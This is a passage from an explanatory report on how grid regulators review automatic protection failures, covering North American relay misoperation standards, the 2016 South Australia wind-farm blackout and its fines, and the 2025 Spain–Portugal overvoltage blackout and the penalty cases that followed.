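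The standard sets no deadline for finishing the repair. The owner chooses its own timetable, must carry out the plan, and must update it if the dates change. The 60 days for writing a plan also start only when the owner identifies a cause. An earlier version required owners to keep investigating misoperations with no known cause. NERC retired that requirement in a review meant to make its standards more efficient. The change saves effort on cases that may never be explained, but it leaves unexplained misoperations with no deadline for a plan.

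But NERC treats these duties as important. In 2015 FERC directed it to raise the risk factor for all of them from medium to high, which affects the penalty for failing to perform them.

The reviewer has to ask whether a relay's action was right for the grid as well as whether the relay followed its settings. The Sammis–Star relay followed its settings, but its action was probably a misoperation under the current definition, as an unnecessary trip without a fault. An owner might argue that the relay did what its engineers intended, since the definition refers to a failure "to operate as intended for protection purposes". But the standard counts a trip caused by a settings error as a misoperation in another of its examples, where a newly energised capacitor bank disconnects itself.

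### PRC-012: emergency actions approved in advance

Some automatic systems, called remedial action schemes, do more than disconnect faulty equipment. They take pre-programmed emergency actions under particular grid conditions. Suppose two parallel lines carry power from a large hydroelectric plant to a city. If one line fails while the plant is running at full output, the other will overload. A scheme could detect the failure and disconnect two of the plant's generators within a fraction of a second, before the second line trips.

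These schemes disconnect healthy equipment on purpose, so they can do harm if they act at the wrong moment. For years no enforceable national standard required a review before they went into service. Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* explains that FERC considered the original review standard a "fill in the blank" document, objected that NERC had given responsibilities to the wrong bodies, and ruled the standard unenforceable. FERC approved a replacement about a decade later.

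NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023) combines control in advance with review of each operation:

| Stage | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a new or changed scheme | The reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid over a wide area | Four months to give feedback, and the owner must fix any problems and get approval before using the scheme |
| Evaluation of every existing scheme | The planning coordinator | At least every five years |
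| Analysis of each operation, or failure to operate | The owner takes part | 120 days |
| Corrective action plan after a deficiency | The owner takes part | Six months |
| Functional test | The owner takes part | Every six years, or every twelve for schemes that cannot cause a cascade |

The five-year evaluation tests for failures that have not yet happened. Planners must check that the scheme still solves the problem it was designed for, since that problem may have changed as new power plants and lines joined the grid. They must also check that the scheme does not interact badly with other schemes or protection systems. If a scheme is large enough to contribute to a cascade, the grid must remain stable when a single broken component sets off the scheme by accident, and must still perform adequately when a single broken component stops the scheme from working.

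After an operation, reviewers check whether the conditions justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether it helped, and whether it had unintended effects. A scheme can respond as designed without helping, for example by disconnecting the intended generators on a grid that has changed so much that this no longer prevents the overload.

### The misoperation rate

NERC tracks misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). In the western region, owners reported 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. MRO, the regional body for the north-central United States and two Canadian provinces, had a rate of nearly 6% in 2024, its lowest in six years, and projected a similar rate for 2025 (Bernhagen, *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through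 Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*). NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) still listed misoperations as a concern because a misoperation can make a disturbance much more severe.

People cause many of these errors. In a 2011 letter quoted in PRC-004-6, Gerry Cauley, then NERC's president, wrote that relays rarely fail because of an internal fault. More often the cause is wrong settings, poor coordination with other devices, poor maintenance, or a failed communication channel or power supply. *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the Department of Energy, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category and that most misoperations involved line protection.

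Setting relays to favor tripping makes sense for a single line. A real fault that a relay misses can destroy equipment and endanger people, while an unnecessary trip usually does little harm because power flows through other lines. When the other lines are overloaded too, unnecessary trips become much more dangerous, as they did in 2003.

A falling misoperation rate is weak evidence that the review requirement works. All owners must follow PRC-004, so there is no comparison group. Over the same years, many were also replacing old relays with digital ones, which make better recordings but can be set incorrectly in new ways. Weather also affects the rate. If relays misoperate 50 times in a year with 1,000 operations, the rate is 5%. If a stormy year adds 500 correct operations and no mistakes, the rate falls to 3.3% although no relay has improved.

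Owners also classify their own operations, so the rate, like the count of self-reported breaches, depends partly on how carefully they report. MRO spent part of 2025 improving the quality of its data.

The misoperation rate still helps identify recurrent problems. A region with about 5,000 operations a year has enough cases to detect a change of one percentage point from one year to the next, and owners can see which causes are becoming more common. WECC's protection engineers publish the main causes and recommended practices each year, in reports such as the *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025). NERC (2026) plans to publish its first annual national analysis of misoperations by the end of the year, and says it will examine particular events in depth for protection engineers instead of reporting more metrics.

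### Why reviewing each operation works for relays

Relays suit this kind of review because they operate often. An owner with a bad setting on one relay will usually learn about it from a minor fault, long before a major emergency. The consequences are normally small enough to tolerate, so owners can learn from their mistakes.

Protection engineers also have evidence to review after an event, including relay logs, records of the order in which devices acted, and recordings of current and voltage. NERC standards require owners to maintain recording equipment at selected locations. ReliabilityFirst's *PRC-002-2 Corrective Action Plans* (2023) describes a requirement that owners restore a failed recorder within 90 days of discovering the failure or file a plan to do so.

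A relay also applies a fixed rule, so an engineer can feed the recorded voltages and currents into a relay of the same model, with the same settings, and see whether it trips again. The engineer can then change a setting and replay the event to check whether the new setting would have worked. This would be much harder if the relay changed its own rule between the event and the review.

The correction cannot undo the trip that revealed the problem, but it applies to every later operation. Because the owner must also consider its other sites, one small error can lead to corrections on dozens of relays. This duty covers only the owner's own equipment, so another utility with the same relay and the same mistake has to learn about it in some other way. That is one reason to publish an industry-wide analysis.

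### Rare joint failures

Frequent small errors reveal much less about rare failures in which many devices act together. If fourteen relays each had an independent 4.3% chance of tripping wrongly, the chance that all fourteen would do so would be 0.043 to the power of 14, or less than one in ten million trillion. Yet fourteen lines tripped this way in under five minutes in 2003. The relays were not independent, because all had a reach so long that load could look like a fault, and each trip increased the load on the remaining lines. Investigators called these relays the "common mode of failure".

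The misoperation rate cannot detect this kind of weakness. A thousand relays with excessive reach can have perfect records until the first day of extreme load, when many of them trip in succession.

Severe events are also too rare to learn from statistically. WECC says its region typically has fewer than one a year in the more serious categories. Suppose severe events happen once every two years on average, and a new rule halves the rate. Over the following decade, the region would expect two or three severe events instead of five. But even if the rule did nothing, there would be about a one in eight chance of two or fewer, so a decade of results would not settle whether the rule worked.

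Replaying a cascade is also much harder than replaying a single relay's decision. The investigators of the 2003 blackout simulated the grid at 240 steps per second. Their model matched the recorded data closely until 16:10:40, but much of the collapse came after that. Some recordings were also too coarse. The system that recorded power flows in Michigan took a reading every two seconds, so it missed the fastest swings. The investigators warned that it might never be possible to prove every explanation.

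Review did work after 2003, but only once a major blackout had exposed a weakness the relays shared. PRC-023 then turned the finding into a limit on every relay it covers, and PRC-012 requires planners to look for harmful interactions before they occur. Both standards are controls in advance, and each works only for the failures that people foresaw when they wrote it.

The reviews also leave out many automatic actions. PRC-004 does not apply to the control functions of generators or high-voltage direct-current links, or to the protection of individual small generating units if a misoperation affects 75 megavolt-amperes or less. These exclusions keep the workload manageable, but a wind or solar plant may contain many such units, and several plants can respond to the same disturbance at once. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's newest *State of Reliability*, names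 inverter-based plants and data centres among the growing risks.

A limit written after one blackout may also do nothing to prevent the next. PRC-023 stops relays from tripping on heavy load as if it were a fault, so it would not have affected the overvoltage protection that disconnected generators in Spain in 2025.

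## South Australia, 2016: wind farms fined for unapproved settings

In September 2016, a storm set off a protection setting in the turbines of several South Australian wind farms, and the whole state lost power. Until then, the farms' owners had not known the setting existed, so they could not have compared it with a standard, as an engineer reviewing a relay trip can. Australian rules already required written approval for such settings. The repairs took days or weeks, and the last fine came almost six years after the blackout.

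### A protection that counts

A short circuit on a transmission line causes a brief voltage dip over a wide area. Wind turbines have to ride through these dips, or the grid would also lose a lot of generation with every fault. In South Australia, a turbine enters a ride-through mode when the voltage at its terminals falls below 80% or 90% of normal, depending on the model, and returns to ordinary operation once the voltage recovers.

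Repeated voltage dips strain a turbine's tower and drive train. They also heat its internal resistors, which then need time to cool. Manufacturers therefore added a second protection, which counts the dips and shuts the turbine down after a set number within a set time. At Snowtown 2, a wind farm with 90 turbines, the protection acted on the sixth dip within 30 minutes. At Clements Gap and the four Hallett farms, it acted on the third dip within two minutes.

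On 28 September 2016, South Australia's grid had six voltage dips in about 90 seconds. The figures in the table come from *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in eastern and south-eastern Australia.

| Wind farms | Dips the turbines would ride through | Dips they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
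| Clements Gap and the four Hallett farms | 2 | 3 | Most running turbines disconnected; about 198 MW lost |
| Snowtown 2 | 5 | 6 | About 109 MW lost |
| Hornsdale | 5 | 6 | About 85 MW lost |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | Stayed in service |

The Hallett and Clements Gap turbines counted fewer than six dips because the first was too shallow to trigger ride-through mode, and most of the turbines had shut down by the fifth. The Waterloo turbines counted all six and kept running because their limit was higher.

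### How the state lost power

Just before the storm hit the lines, South Australia was using 1,826 MW. Wind farms supplied 883 MW of this and gas plants supplied 330 MW. The rest came through two links with the neighbouring state of Victoria. Tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 km/h then damaged three transmission lines.

| Market time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16:16:46 | First dip, from a fault in Adelaide |
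| 16:17:33, 16:17:59 and 16:18:08 | Second, third and fourth dips |
| 16:18:08.8 | Turbines at Hallett and Clements Gap start to shut down |
| 16:18:13 and 16:18:14 | Fifth and sixth dips, when a line fails, reconnects automatically and fails again |
| 16:18:15.1 | Turbines at Snowtown 2 and Hornsdale shut down |
| 16:18:15.8 | The main link with Victoria trips |
| 16:18:16 | The whole state is without power |

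The grid lost 456 MW from nine wind farms in less than seven seconds. At Snowtown 2, 34 of the 37 turbines in service stopped. Mt Millar's design, unlike that of the other eight farms, cut output to zero during each voltage dip and restored it slowly.

Extra power flowed in from Victoria to fill the gap. Within a second, a protection system that detects when two grids are falling out of step had disconnected the main link, and South Australia lost about another 900 MW. The last defence was an automatic scheme like the one that acted in Florida in 2008. It disconnects customers in stages once the grid's frequency falls below 49 hertz. Its relays and breakers needed 150 to 250 milliseconds to act, and the frequency fell below 47 hertz before they could make much difference.

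About 850,000 customers lost power. The first had it back by 19:00, and 80–90% of the demand that could be restored was back by midnight. Some customers had no power until 11 October.

AEMO's simulations indicated that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept running, even if high winds had then stopped another 200 MW of turbines. AEMO could not rule out that some later event would have caused a blackout anyway, but it knew of no damage that would have done so. *Blackout final report* (2017), a news story in Adelaide's InDaily, reported that a "previously unknown technical setting", not the variability of wind, had been the key factor.

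### An approval that nobody sought

The wind farms had gone through a demanding approval process. A company that wants to connect a generator in Australia must agree on performance standards with the network owner, in this case ElectraNet, which consults AEMO on requirements that affect grid security. The Federal Court judgment *Australian Energy Regulator v Snowtown Wind Farm Stage 2 Pty Ltd* (White, 2020) set out the standards for Snowtown 2. The farm had to keep running for 0.85 seconds with the voltage below 15% of normal, for 1.6 seconds between 15% and 40%, and so on up to the normal range.

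These standards covered how deep a voltage dip might be and how long it might last. Neither they nor the National Electricity Rules specified how many dips the turbines had to survive, as the Federal Court of Australia's Hornsdale judgment, *Australian Energy Regulator v HWF 1 Pty Ltd* (2021), shows. But a separate clause in the rules required a generator to get written approval from the network owner, and usually AEMO too, before applying protection settings needed to meet the standards. Without that approval, the generator was not allowed to supply power.

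Snowtown 2 supplied power for just over three years without it. Several people could have noticed:

- The manufacturer, Siemens, chose the numbers at Snowtown 2, and another manufacturer, Suzlon, chose them at Hallett and Clements Gap. Neither ElectraNet nor AEMO received them for approval.
- The owner of Snowtown 2 had a compliance programme, as the rules required, but never assessed this protection against its agreed standard. It learned that the settings lacked approval only after the blackout.
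- AEMO studied each farm in simulations before connection, but the computer models that the applicants supplied left the counting function out.
- AEMO also compared each farm's behaviour in real faults with the simulations. None of the faults it had examined had revealed the limit.

A direct test would have been difficult because it means deliberately causing a fault on a working grid. Some European countries test single turbines in isolation, but as far as AEMO knew, nobody had used those tests for several voltage dips in quick succession. AEMO also knew of no reports of the problem from other countries.

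The approval process relied on the owners to disclose their settings, but the owners did not know what the manufacturers had installed. The rules required AEMO to assume that every generator met its standards unless it learned otherwise. AEMO therefore assumed the turbines would stay connected when it calculated how much power the grid could safely carry, and it had no reason to look for the mistake.

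Manufacturers sell the same model to many owners, so one hidden feature can affect several wind farms at once. AEMO called this a "type" risk and recommended a new process for managing it. The relays of 2003 also shared a weakness, but their owners could look up the settings.

### Repairs in days, penalties in years

Five days after the blackout, AEMO began to treat the simultaneous loss of several wind farms as an event it had to plan for, and capped their output until their owners raised the limits. The owner of Clements Gap told AEMO the same day that it had asked Suzlon to change the settings.

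| Date | Days after the blackout | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2016 | 5 | AEMO caps the output of the affected wind farms |
| About 4 October 2016 | 6 | Suzlon raises the limit at Clements Gap from 3 dips in two minutes to between 15 and 20 |
| 10 October 2016 | 12 | Snowtown 2 now shuts down only after more than 20 dips in two hours |
| 23 December 2016 | 86 | AEMO approves new settings at the Hallett farms, which now shut down on the seventh dip in two minutes |
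| 6 August 2019 | 1,042 | The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) starts court proceedings against four operators |
| 22 December 2020 | 1,546 | Snowtown 2 penalty: A$1 million |
| 1 July 2021 | 1,737 | Clements Gap penalty: A$1.1 million; Hornsdale penalty: A$550,000 |
| 28 June 2022 | 2,099 | Hallett penalty: A$3.5 million |

Penalizing Snowtown 2 took more than a hundred times as long as fixing its settings. When the AER went to court, all the farms in the case had been running with new settings for more than two and a half years.

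With the new settings, the Hallett and Clements Gap turbines that were running on 3 March 2017 stayed connected through three severe grid faults in two seconds. AEMO thought the old settings would probably have disconnected some or all of them.

AEMO's cap probably did more to speed up the repairs than the distant prospect of a fine. A cap can cost an owner sales from the first day, and it ends when the owner fixes the problem. It is also a control in advance, although AEMO could impose it only because it had learned from the blackout what to look for.

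Even after the repairs, the turbines could ride through only a limited number of voltage dips. The Hallett turbines can now ride through six in two minutes, the number that occurred in 2016. Other farms could ride through ten in half an hour, but ElectraNet's network had once had eleven faults in that time. AEMO thought a repeat was unlikely to affect all the farms equally, because they are far apart.

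### What the fines amounted to

Under the law at the time, the maximum penalty was A$100,000 plus A$10,000 for each day that a breach continued. Snowtown 2's breach lasted 1,126 days, so the maximum was

A$100,000 + 1,126 × A$10,000 = A$11.36 million

The actual penalty of A$1 million comes to A$888 a day, compared with a maximum of about A$10,089 a day.

| Wind farms | Length of breach | Penalty | Maximum | Penalty as share of maximum | Penalty per day |
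|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowtown 2 | 1,126 days | A$1 million | A$11.36 million | 9% | A$888 |
| Clements Gap | 1,155 days | A$1.1 million | A$11.65 million | 9% | A$952 |
| Hornsdale | 131 days | A$550,000 | A$1.4 million | 39% | A$4,198 |
| Hallett (four farms) | 1,235 days | A$3.5 million | A$49.8 million | 7% | A$2,834, or A$709 per farm |

The penalties did not rise in proportion to the length of the breach. Hornsdale had been in breach for only about four months but paid more per day than any other single farm.

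The penalties were small for the companies involved. Snowtown 2's parent, Trustpower, earned about NZ$545 million after tax in the four years around the breach, so the fine equalled roughly three days of its profit. The penalties were also small compared with the harm from the blackout, though the court did not impose them for the blackout itself. At A$10,000 for each undelivered megawatt-hour, a round figure like the one used above for Florida, a blackout of 1,826 MW costs the public about A$18 million an hour. The four penalties total A$6.15 million, which would cover about 20 minutes.

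### How the court set the penalties

All four operators admitted using unapproved settings, and each agreed a penalty with the AER. A judge still had to decide whether each amount was appropriate. In the Snowtown 2 case, Justice White treated deterrence as the main, and perhaps the only, purpose of a civil penalty. The amount should discourage the company and others in the industry from making a "cynical calculation" of penalties against profits, without being oppressive.

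The breach was serious because it lasted more than three years, during which the owner never assessed the protection, and because it undermined AEMO's ability to keep the grid secure. In the company's favour, the breach was neither intentional nor reckless, and the company had no earlier breaches, gained nothing from this one and acted quickly once it knew. It also settled in principle before the AER had filed any evidence, while the other three operators were still defending their cases. White thought this cooperation alone justified a reduction. AGL, which ran the Hallett farms, settled last, and its late cooperation was one reason for its higher penalty.

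In *Australian Energy Regulator v AGL HP 1 Pty Ltd*, Besanko (2022) accepted both sides' argument that the penalty should be large enough to make generators find out about every setting on their turbines and disclose it. A fine could then deter even breaches that an owner would otherwise not know about. This makes sense because an owner can question its supplier before buying, and AEMO usually cannot. Still, the incentive depends on somebody discovering the breach, and this one came to light only because of six voltage dips in 90 seconds. The AER did not bring cases against Siemens or Suzlon, which had chosen the settings.

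The court also ordered each operator to hire an independent expert to review its compliance programme and to send the AER a report signed by its chief executive. The operators gave the AER binding undertakings as well. According to the AER, these required them to update their farms' performance standards, have an independent expert review them, and get approval from ElectraNet and AEMO. The documents that AEMO relies on would then include the counting function.

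None of the judgments establishes what caused the blackout. When the AER started the proceedings, it said the operators' failures had contributed to the blackout. Snowtown 2's owner admitted using unapproved settings, but not that the shutdown of its turbines broke the rules or that the settings had caused the shutdown. The AER later dropped these claims against all four operators. AEMO's engineering analysis is therefore still the best evidence of the cause, though no court has tested it.

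If the owners had asked for approval, ElectraNet and AEMO might have accepted the same settings, since nobody was then planning for six voltage dips in 90 seconds. AGL maintained in 2017 that its farms had performed as designed and met their standards. The harm, according to Besanko, was that AEMO had incomplete information, which weakened its ability to set safe limits for the grid.

### Criticism, and new rules

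The court action angered much of the industry. According to a 2022 review of the dispute by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Catherine Tanna, then head of the power company EnergyAustralia, had called the action a "blame game", and Kane Thornton of the Clean Energy Council, an industry body, had feared it would revive misleading claims about wind power. Others asked why the AER had not sued the owners of fossil-fuel plants that had failed to help restart the grid.

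The critics could also point to the AER's treatment of AEMO. The AER's *Black System Event Compliance Report*, published in 2018, found that AEMO had breached five clauses of the rules, for example by not taking all reasonable steps to keep itself informed of abnormal conditions. The AER recommended improvements instead of taking enforcement action, because it regarded the breaches as administrative and found that AEMO had met its core duties. The wind farm owners had fixed their problem quickly, but their case went to court. Gilbert + Tobin observed that neither the owners nor AEMO had specifically considered the settings before the blackout.

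Coal and gas generators had caused earlier disruptions in the state when they also failed to ride through voltage disturbances because of complex control software, according to AEMO's chair, whom the state's treasurer quoted in parliament (Parliament of South Australia, 2017). White (2021), in *Australian Energy Regulator v Pacific Hydro Clements Gap Pty Ltd*, noted two 2005 penalties for failing to meet ride-through standards. In each case the tribunal imposed the maximum, A$300,000 for three breaches and A$100,000 for one, and then suspended at least half of it. These penalties did not lead the wind farm owners to check their turbines.

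Parliament has since raised the maximum penalties. Since 29 January 2021, according to the AER, the maximum for certain breaches has been the greatest of A$10 million, three times the benefit gained, or 10% of annual turnover. The four wind farm cases fell under the old law. One of the three AGL companies had revenue of about A$499 million in 2016–17, so 10% of its turnover would have been about A$50 million, four times the old maximum for one of its farms. The increase matters most for short breaches, because the old maximum started low and grew by only A$10,000 a day.

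The rules for the grid itself also changed:

- In September 2017, network owners became responsible for keeping enough inertia on the grid, which slows a fall in frequency, and enough system strength, which helps inverters to stay connected. Another change that month clarified which model data generators must give to AEMO and the network owners.
- In September 2018, new technical standards for generators seeking to connect took effect, with a new process for negotiating them.
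- In June 2021, a broader regular review of risks to the power system replaced a narrower one that dealt with frequency.
- In March 2022, AEMO gained wider powers to prepare for "indistinct" events, such as a storm that could damage many pieces of equipment, when nobody can say which.

The fines cannot have caused the 2017 and 2018 changes, which came before the AER went to court. The changes to model data and connection standards relate most closely to what went wrong at Snowtown 2, because they affect what an owner must establish before a plant starts supplying power.

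The fines may still have persuaded other owners to check their settings, but there is no count of how many did. Breaches of performance standards have continued. *Australian Energy Regulator v Callide Power Trading Pty Ltd* (Derrington, 2025) concerned a generating unit at the Callide C coal plant in Queensland that had not met its standards and had failed catastrophically.

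## Spain and Portugal, 2025: a fast blackout and the penalty cases that followed

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout hit more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the official investigation. As in South Australia, generators disconnected automatically because of settings that people had chosen earlier. This time no storm had damaged the grid, and the trigger was high voltage.

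The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E), the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts two weeks after the blackout, and the panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Four weeks after the panel's report, Spain's energy regulator, the Comisión Nacional de los Mercados y la Competencia (CNMC), started opening penalty cases. It was still preparing the first fines in December 2026.

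### Reactive power and overvoltage

On an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around wires and coils without reaching a customer. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). Equipment can raise the voltage nearby by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power.

A transmission line does both. The electric field around its wires supplies reactive power, in an amount that depends on the voltage. The magnetic field absorbs it, in proportion to the square of the current. The net supply is roughly

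Q = B × V² − 3 × X × I²

Here V is the voltage in kilovolts, I is the current in kiloamperes, and B and X are constants that depend on the line's length and design. For a 400 kV line about 100 km long, illustrative values are B = 0.000375 siemens and X = 30 ohms. With 600 MW flowing, the line supplies 60 Mvar of reactive power and absorbs about 68, so the two nearly balance. With 200 MW flowing, it still supplies 60 Mvar but absorbs less than 8. A lightly loaded grid therefore has a surplus of reactive power, and its voltage rises unless something absorbs the surplus.

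Grid operators can absorb reactive power with shunt reactors, large coils that they connect to the grid when the voltage is high. A reactor is either on or off, but generators can adjust more finely. A plant in voltage control mode absorbs more when the voltage rises and less when it falls.

Under the rules of the time, most Spanish wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in constant proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a plant that absorbs 100 Mvar when it produces 500 MW absorbs 60 Mvar when it produces 300 MW. When such a plant cuts its output, it absorbs less reactive power, which pushes the voltage up.

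### The last 90 seconds

In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid began to swing back and forth at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. Both measures also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kV, within the normal European range.

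| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, and the grid loses 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
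| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still exporting power, disconnects |

The three large losses totalled 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and triggered the protection at other plants. Rooftop solar systems contributed too. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed many of these systems tripping as the voltage on the transmission grid rose. Neither the grid operator nor the local network companies could see or control most rooftop systems.

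Spain and Portugal, like South Australia, have automatic schemes that disconnect customers when the frequency falls. The panel found that these schemes worked as designed, but a surplus of reactive power does not lower the frequency. By the time the frequency fell, the cascade was under way and only seconds remained before the links to France disconnected. Disconnecting customers sooner could also have pushed the voltage even higher, because it takes load off the lines. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe either.

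### Automatic disconnection, manual correction

Overvoltage protection disconnects a plant to keep high voltage from destroying its equipment. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, above the harmonised European limit of 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. An older plant could therefore comply with this requirement and still disconnect at a voltage permitted on the grid.

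Many plants did not even meet that requirement. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides from the panel's media briefing, many protection settings diverged from the applicable requirements or from what the system needed. Some plants had thresholds below the required limit, and others tripped with no delay to let a short spike pass.

Some plants also measured voltage in the wrong place for this purpose. Modern Power Systems reports that protection on the 220 kV side of the Granada transformer, which connected solar, wind and solar-thermal plants to the transmission grid, tripped the transformer. The voltage on that side depends partly on the transformer's adjustment and on the plants behind it, so it can exceed its threshold while the 400 kV grid stays within limits.

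The equipment that protected individual plants acted automatically, but control room staff had to manually switch the shunt reactors, which could have protected the whole grid. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier because the swings had briefly made the voltage too low. To reconnect one, somebody had to notice the voltage rise, choose a reactor and switch it on. Staff had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the loss of the Granada transformer, and another 19 before the losses at Badajoz.

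Large gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants should have supplied the automatic response. Spanish rules required each of them to match a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time, and some fell short. The rule was also poorly suited to an emergency, because a plant could miss its target for 15 minutes in every hour and still comply, while the voltage rise and the collapse together took less than a minute and a half. The rule did not specify how quickly plants should respond, and they faced no financial consequence for missing the target.

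In a presentation at Cambridge, Bialek (2026) counted only ten conventional plants providing dynamic voltage support that day, few of them in the south, where the trouble started. Bialek added that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel found that plants had also failed to deliver the expected reactive power on earlier occasions. Routine audits of performance on ordinary days could have found this weakness before the blackout, but they would have helped only if somebody had then made the plants correct it.

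### What the panel recommended

The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Its main recommendations on settings and voltage control are:

- Generators should use voltage control mode wherever possible instead of a fixed power factor.
- Grid operators should switch shunt reactors automatically.
- Grid operators should keep enough reactive power in reserve for a rapid rise in voltage, and be able to see in real time how much they have.
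- Spain should apply the European limit of 420 kV.
- Grid operators and local network companies should check protection settings, including voltage thresholds and minimum delays, on generators and on the shared transformers that connect them.
- They should also examine every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, much as North American owners review each operation of their relays.
- Small solar systems should have to ride through periods of high voltage.

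Nearly all of these are controls in advance. The exception is examining everyday disconnections, which can miss a bad setting for years, as the relay reviews can. Checking the settings directly avoids that delay.

The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them. It advised national regulators that rules were not enough and that they should also check compliance and use incentives and penalties.

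### The regulator's cases

CNMC announced the first penalty cases on 17 April 2026, 354 days after the blackout. That day, before CNMC had released its list, González (2026) reported nearly 100 cases in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*. But Telecinco's *Red Eléctrica se enfrenta a una sanción de hasta 60 millones* (2026) counted 20, using the list released when the stock market closed.

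The number of cases cannot be determined from CNMC's own notices. The notice of 24 April from CNMC (2026) confirms that it was opening further cases, but refers readers to an online list instead of giving totals, grades or possible fines. The later press counts are consistent with one another. El Español's *Los expedientes de la CNMC a las eléctricas* (2026) counted 56 cases on 29 April, including 25 against the Iberdrola group and 20 against Endesa. Europa Press' *La CNMC incoa ocho nuevos expedientes a las eléctricas* (2026) reported eight more on 4 May, for a total of 64. Two others, opened on 13 May, brought the total to 66.

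| Grade | Cases | Companies | Maximum fine per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious | 3 | Red Eléctrica, the grid operator; Iberdrola's nuclear business; the company that runs the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants | €60 million |
| Serious | 63 | Owners of gas, renewable, nuclear and other plants, and of connection equipment | €6 million |

Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the total at €558 million if every case ended in the maximum fine. It was published in June, when CNMC's president was about to leave office with the cases unresolved.

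Not all of the very serious cases are about voltage. The case against Red Eléctrica concerns its duties to schedule power plants and give the instructions needed for a secure grid, and refers to the mix of plants it scheduled for 28 April. Iberdrola's nuclear case is about reducing output without authorisation or repeatedly failing to be available, which is a different kind of breach from a wrong protection setting.

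On 3 December 2026, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* reported that CNMC had calculated the first fines and was preparing to send them to companies, starting with minor infractions. One case, which CNMC might downgrade from serious to minor, concerns a system at Huéneja, in Granada province, that connects generators to the grid. Spain's Electricity Sector Act caps the fine for a minor infraction at €600,000, a tenth of the cap for a serious one. Europa Press' *La CNMC abre un nuevo expediente en el marco del apagón*, which reported the opening of the case in May, did not link Huéneja to the Granada transformer that tripped first.

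These fines are not final, because companies can contest the allegations and offer evidence. CNMC must decide a case within nine to 18 months, depending on its grade, and El Español's *La CNMC incoa un expediente sancionador a Mercuria Sostenible* (2026) gives 18 months for a serious one. According to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026), CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027, 23 months after the blackout, and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. An 18-month limit for that case would end in October 2027. Even that would be quicker than in Australia, where the first wind farm penalty took more than four years.

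### Why a cascade is hard to punish

The panel left questions of liability to national authorities. Its members included experts from Red Eléctrica and from CNMC itself, and its leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators. An inquiry that assigns no blame should get candid answers more easily, but this one still had trouble getting data. The panel asked for a permanent data-sharing arrangement so that legal negotiations would not delay the next investigation.

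CNMC has not assigned blame either. In its notice of 24 April, it explained that the facts in these cases do not by themselves establish that the companies caused the blackout, because it had many causes. Some cases concern conduct on other days, and some of the suspected breaches lasted for long periods. Lawyers quoted by El Español compared this to drivers ignoring a stop sign for years and the authorities noticing only when two cars collided.

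CNMC opened the first 19 cases it classed as serious, and later the Huéneja case, under a provision for breaches that involve no risk to supply and no serious damage. Using this provision means CNMC does not have to prove that a particular plant helped to cause the blackout.

Proving it would be difficult even with perfect data. Suppose a grid collapses once it loses 1,500 MW, and ten plants of 200 MW each disconnect too early. Had any one of them stayed connected, the grid would still have lost 1,800 MW and collapsed, so each owner could truthfully say that its own mistake made no difference. If the grid instead collapsed only after losing 2,000 MW, any one plant could have prevented the blackout by staying connected, and each owner could be blamed for all of it.

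The causes of the Iberian cascade were harder to separate than that, because each loss also raised the voltage at other plants. The Granada transformer carried less than a fifth of the 2,010 MW lost in the three large events, but its loss came first and may have mattered more than its size suggests. The role of the Sammis–Star line in 2003 is similarly hard to judge.

Part of the problem came from conduct that broke no rule. A wind farm that ran at a fixed power factor was doing what Spanish regulations required. An owner whose setting met the requirements but did not suit the grid had also complied. Regulators cannot fairly fine either of them, so only a change in the rules can correct such conduct.

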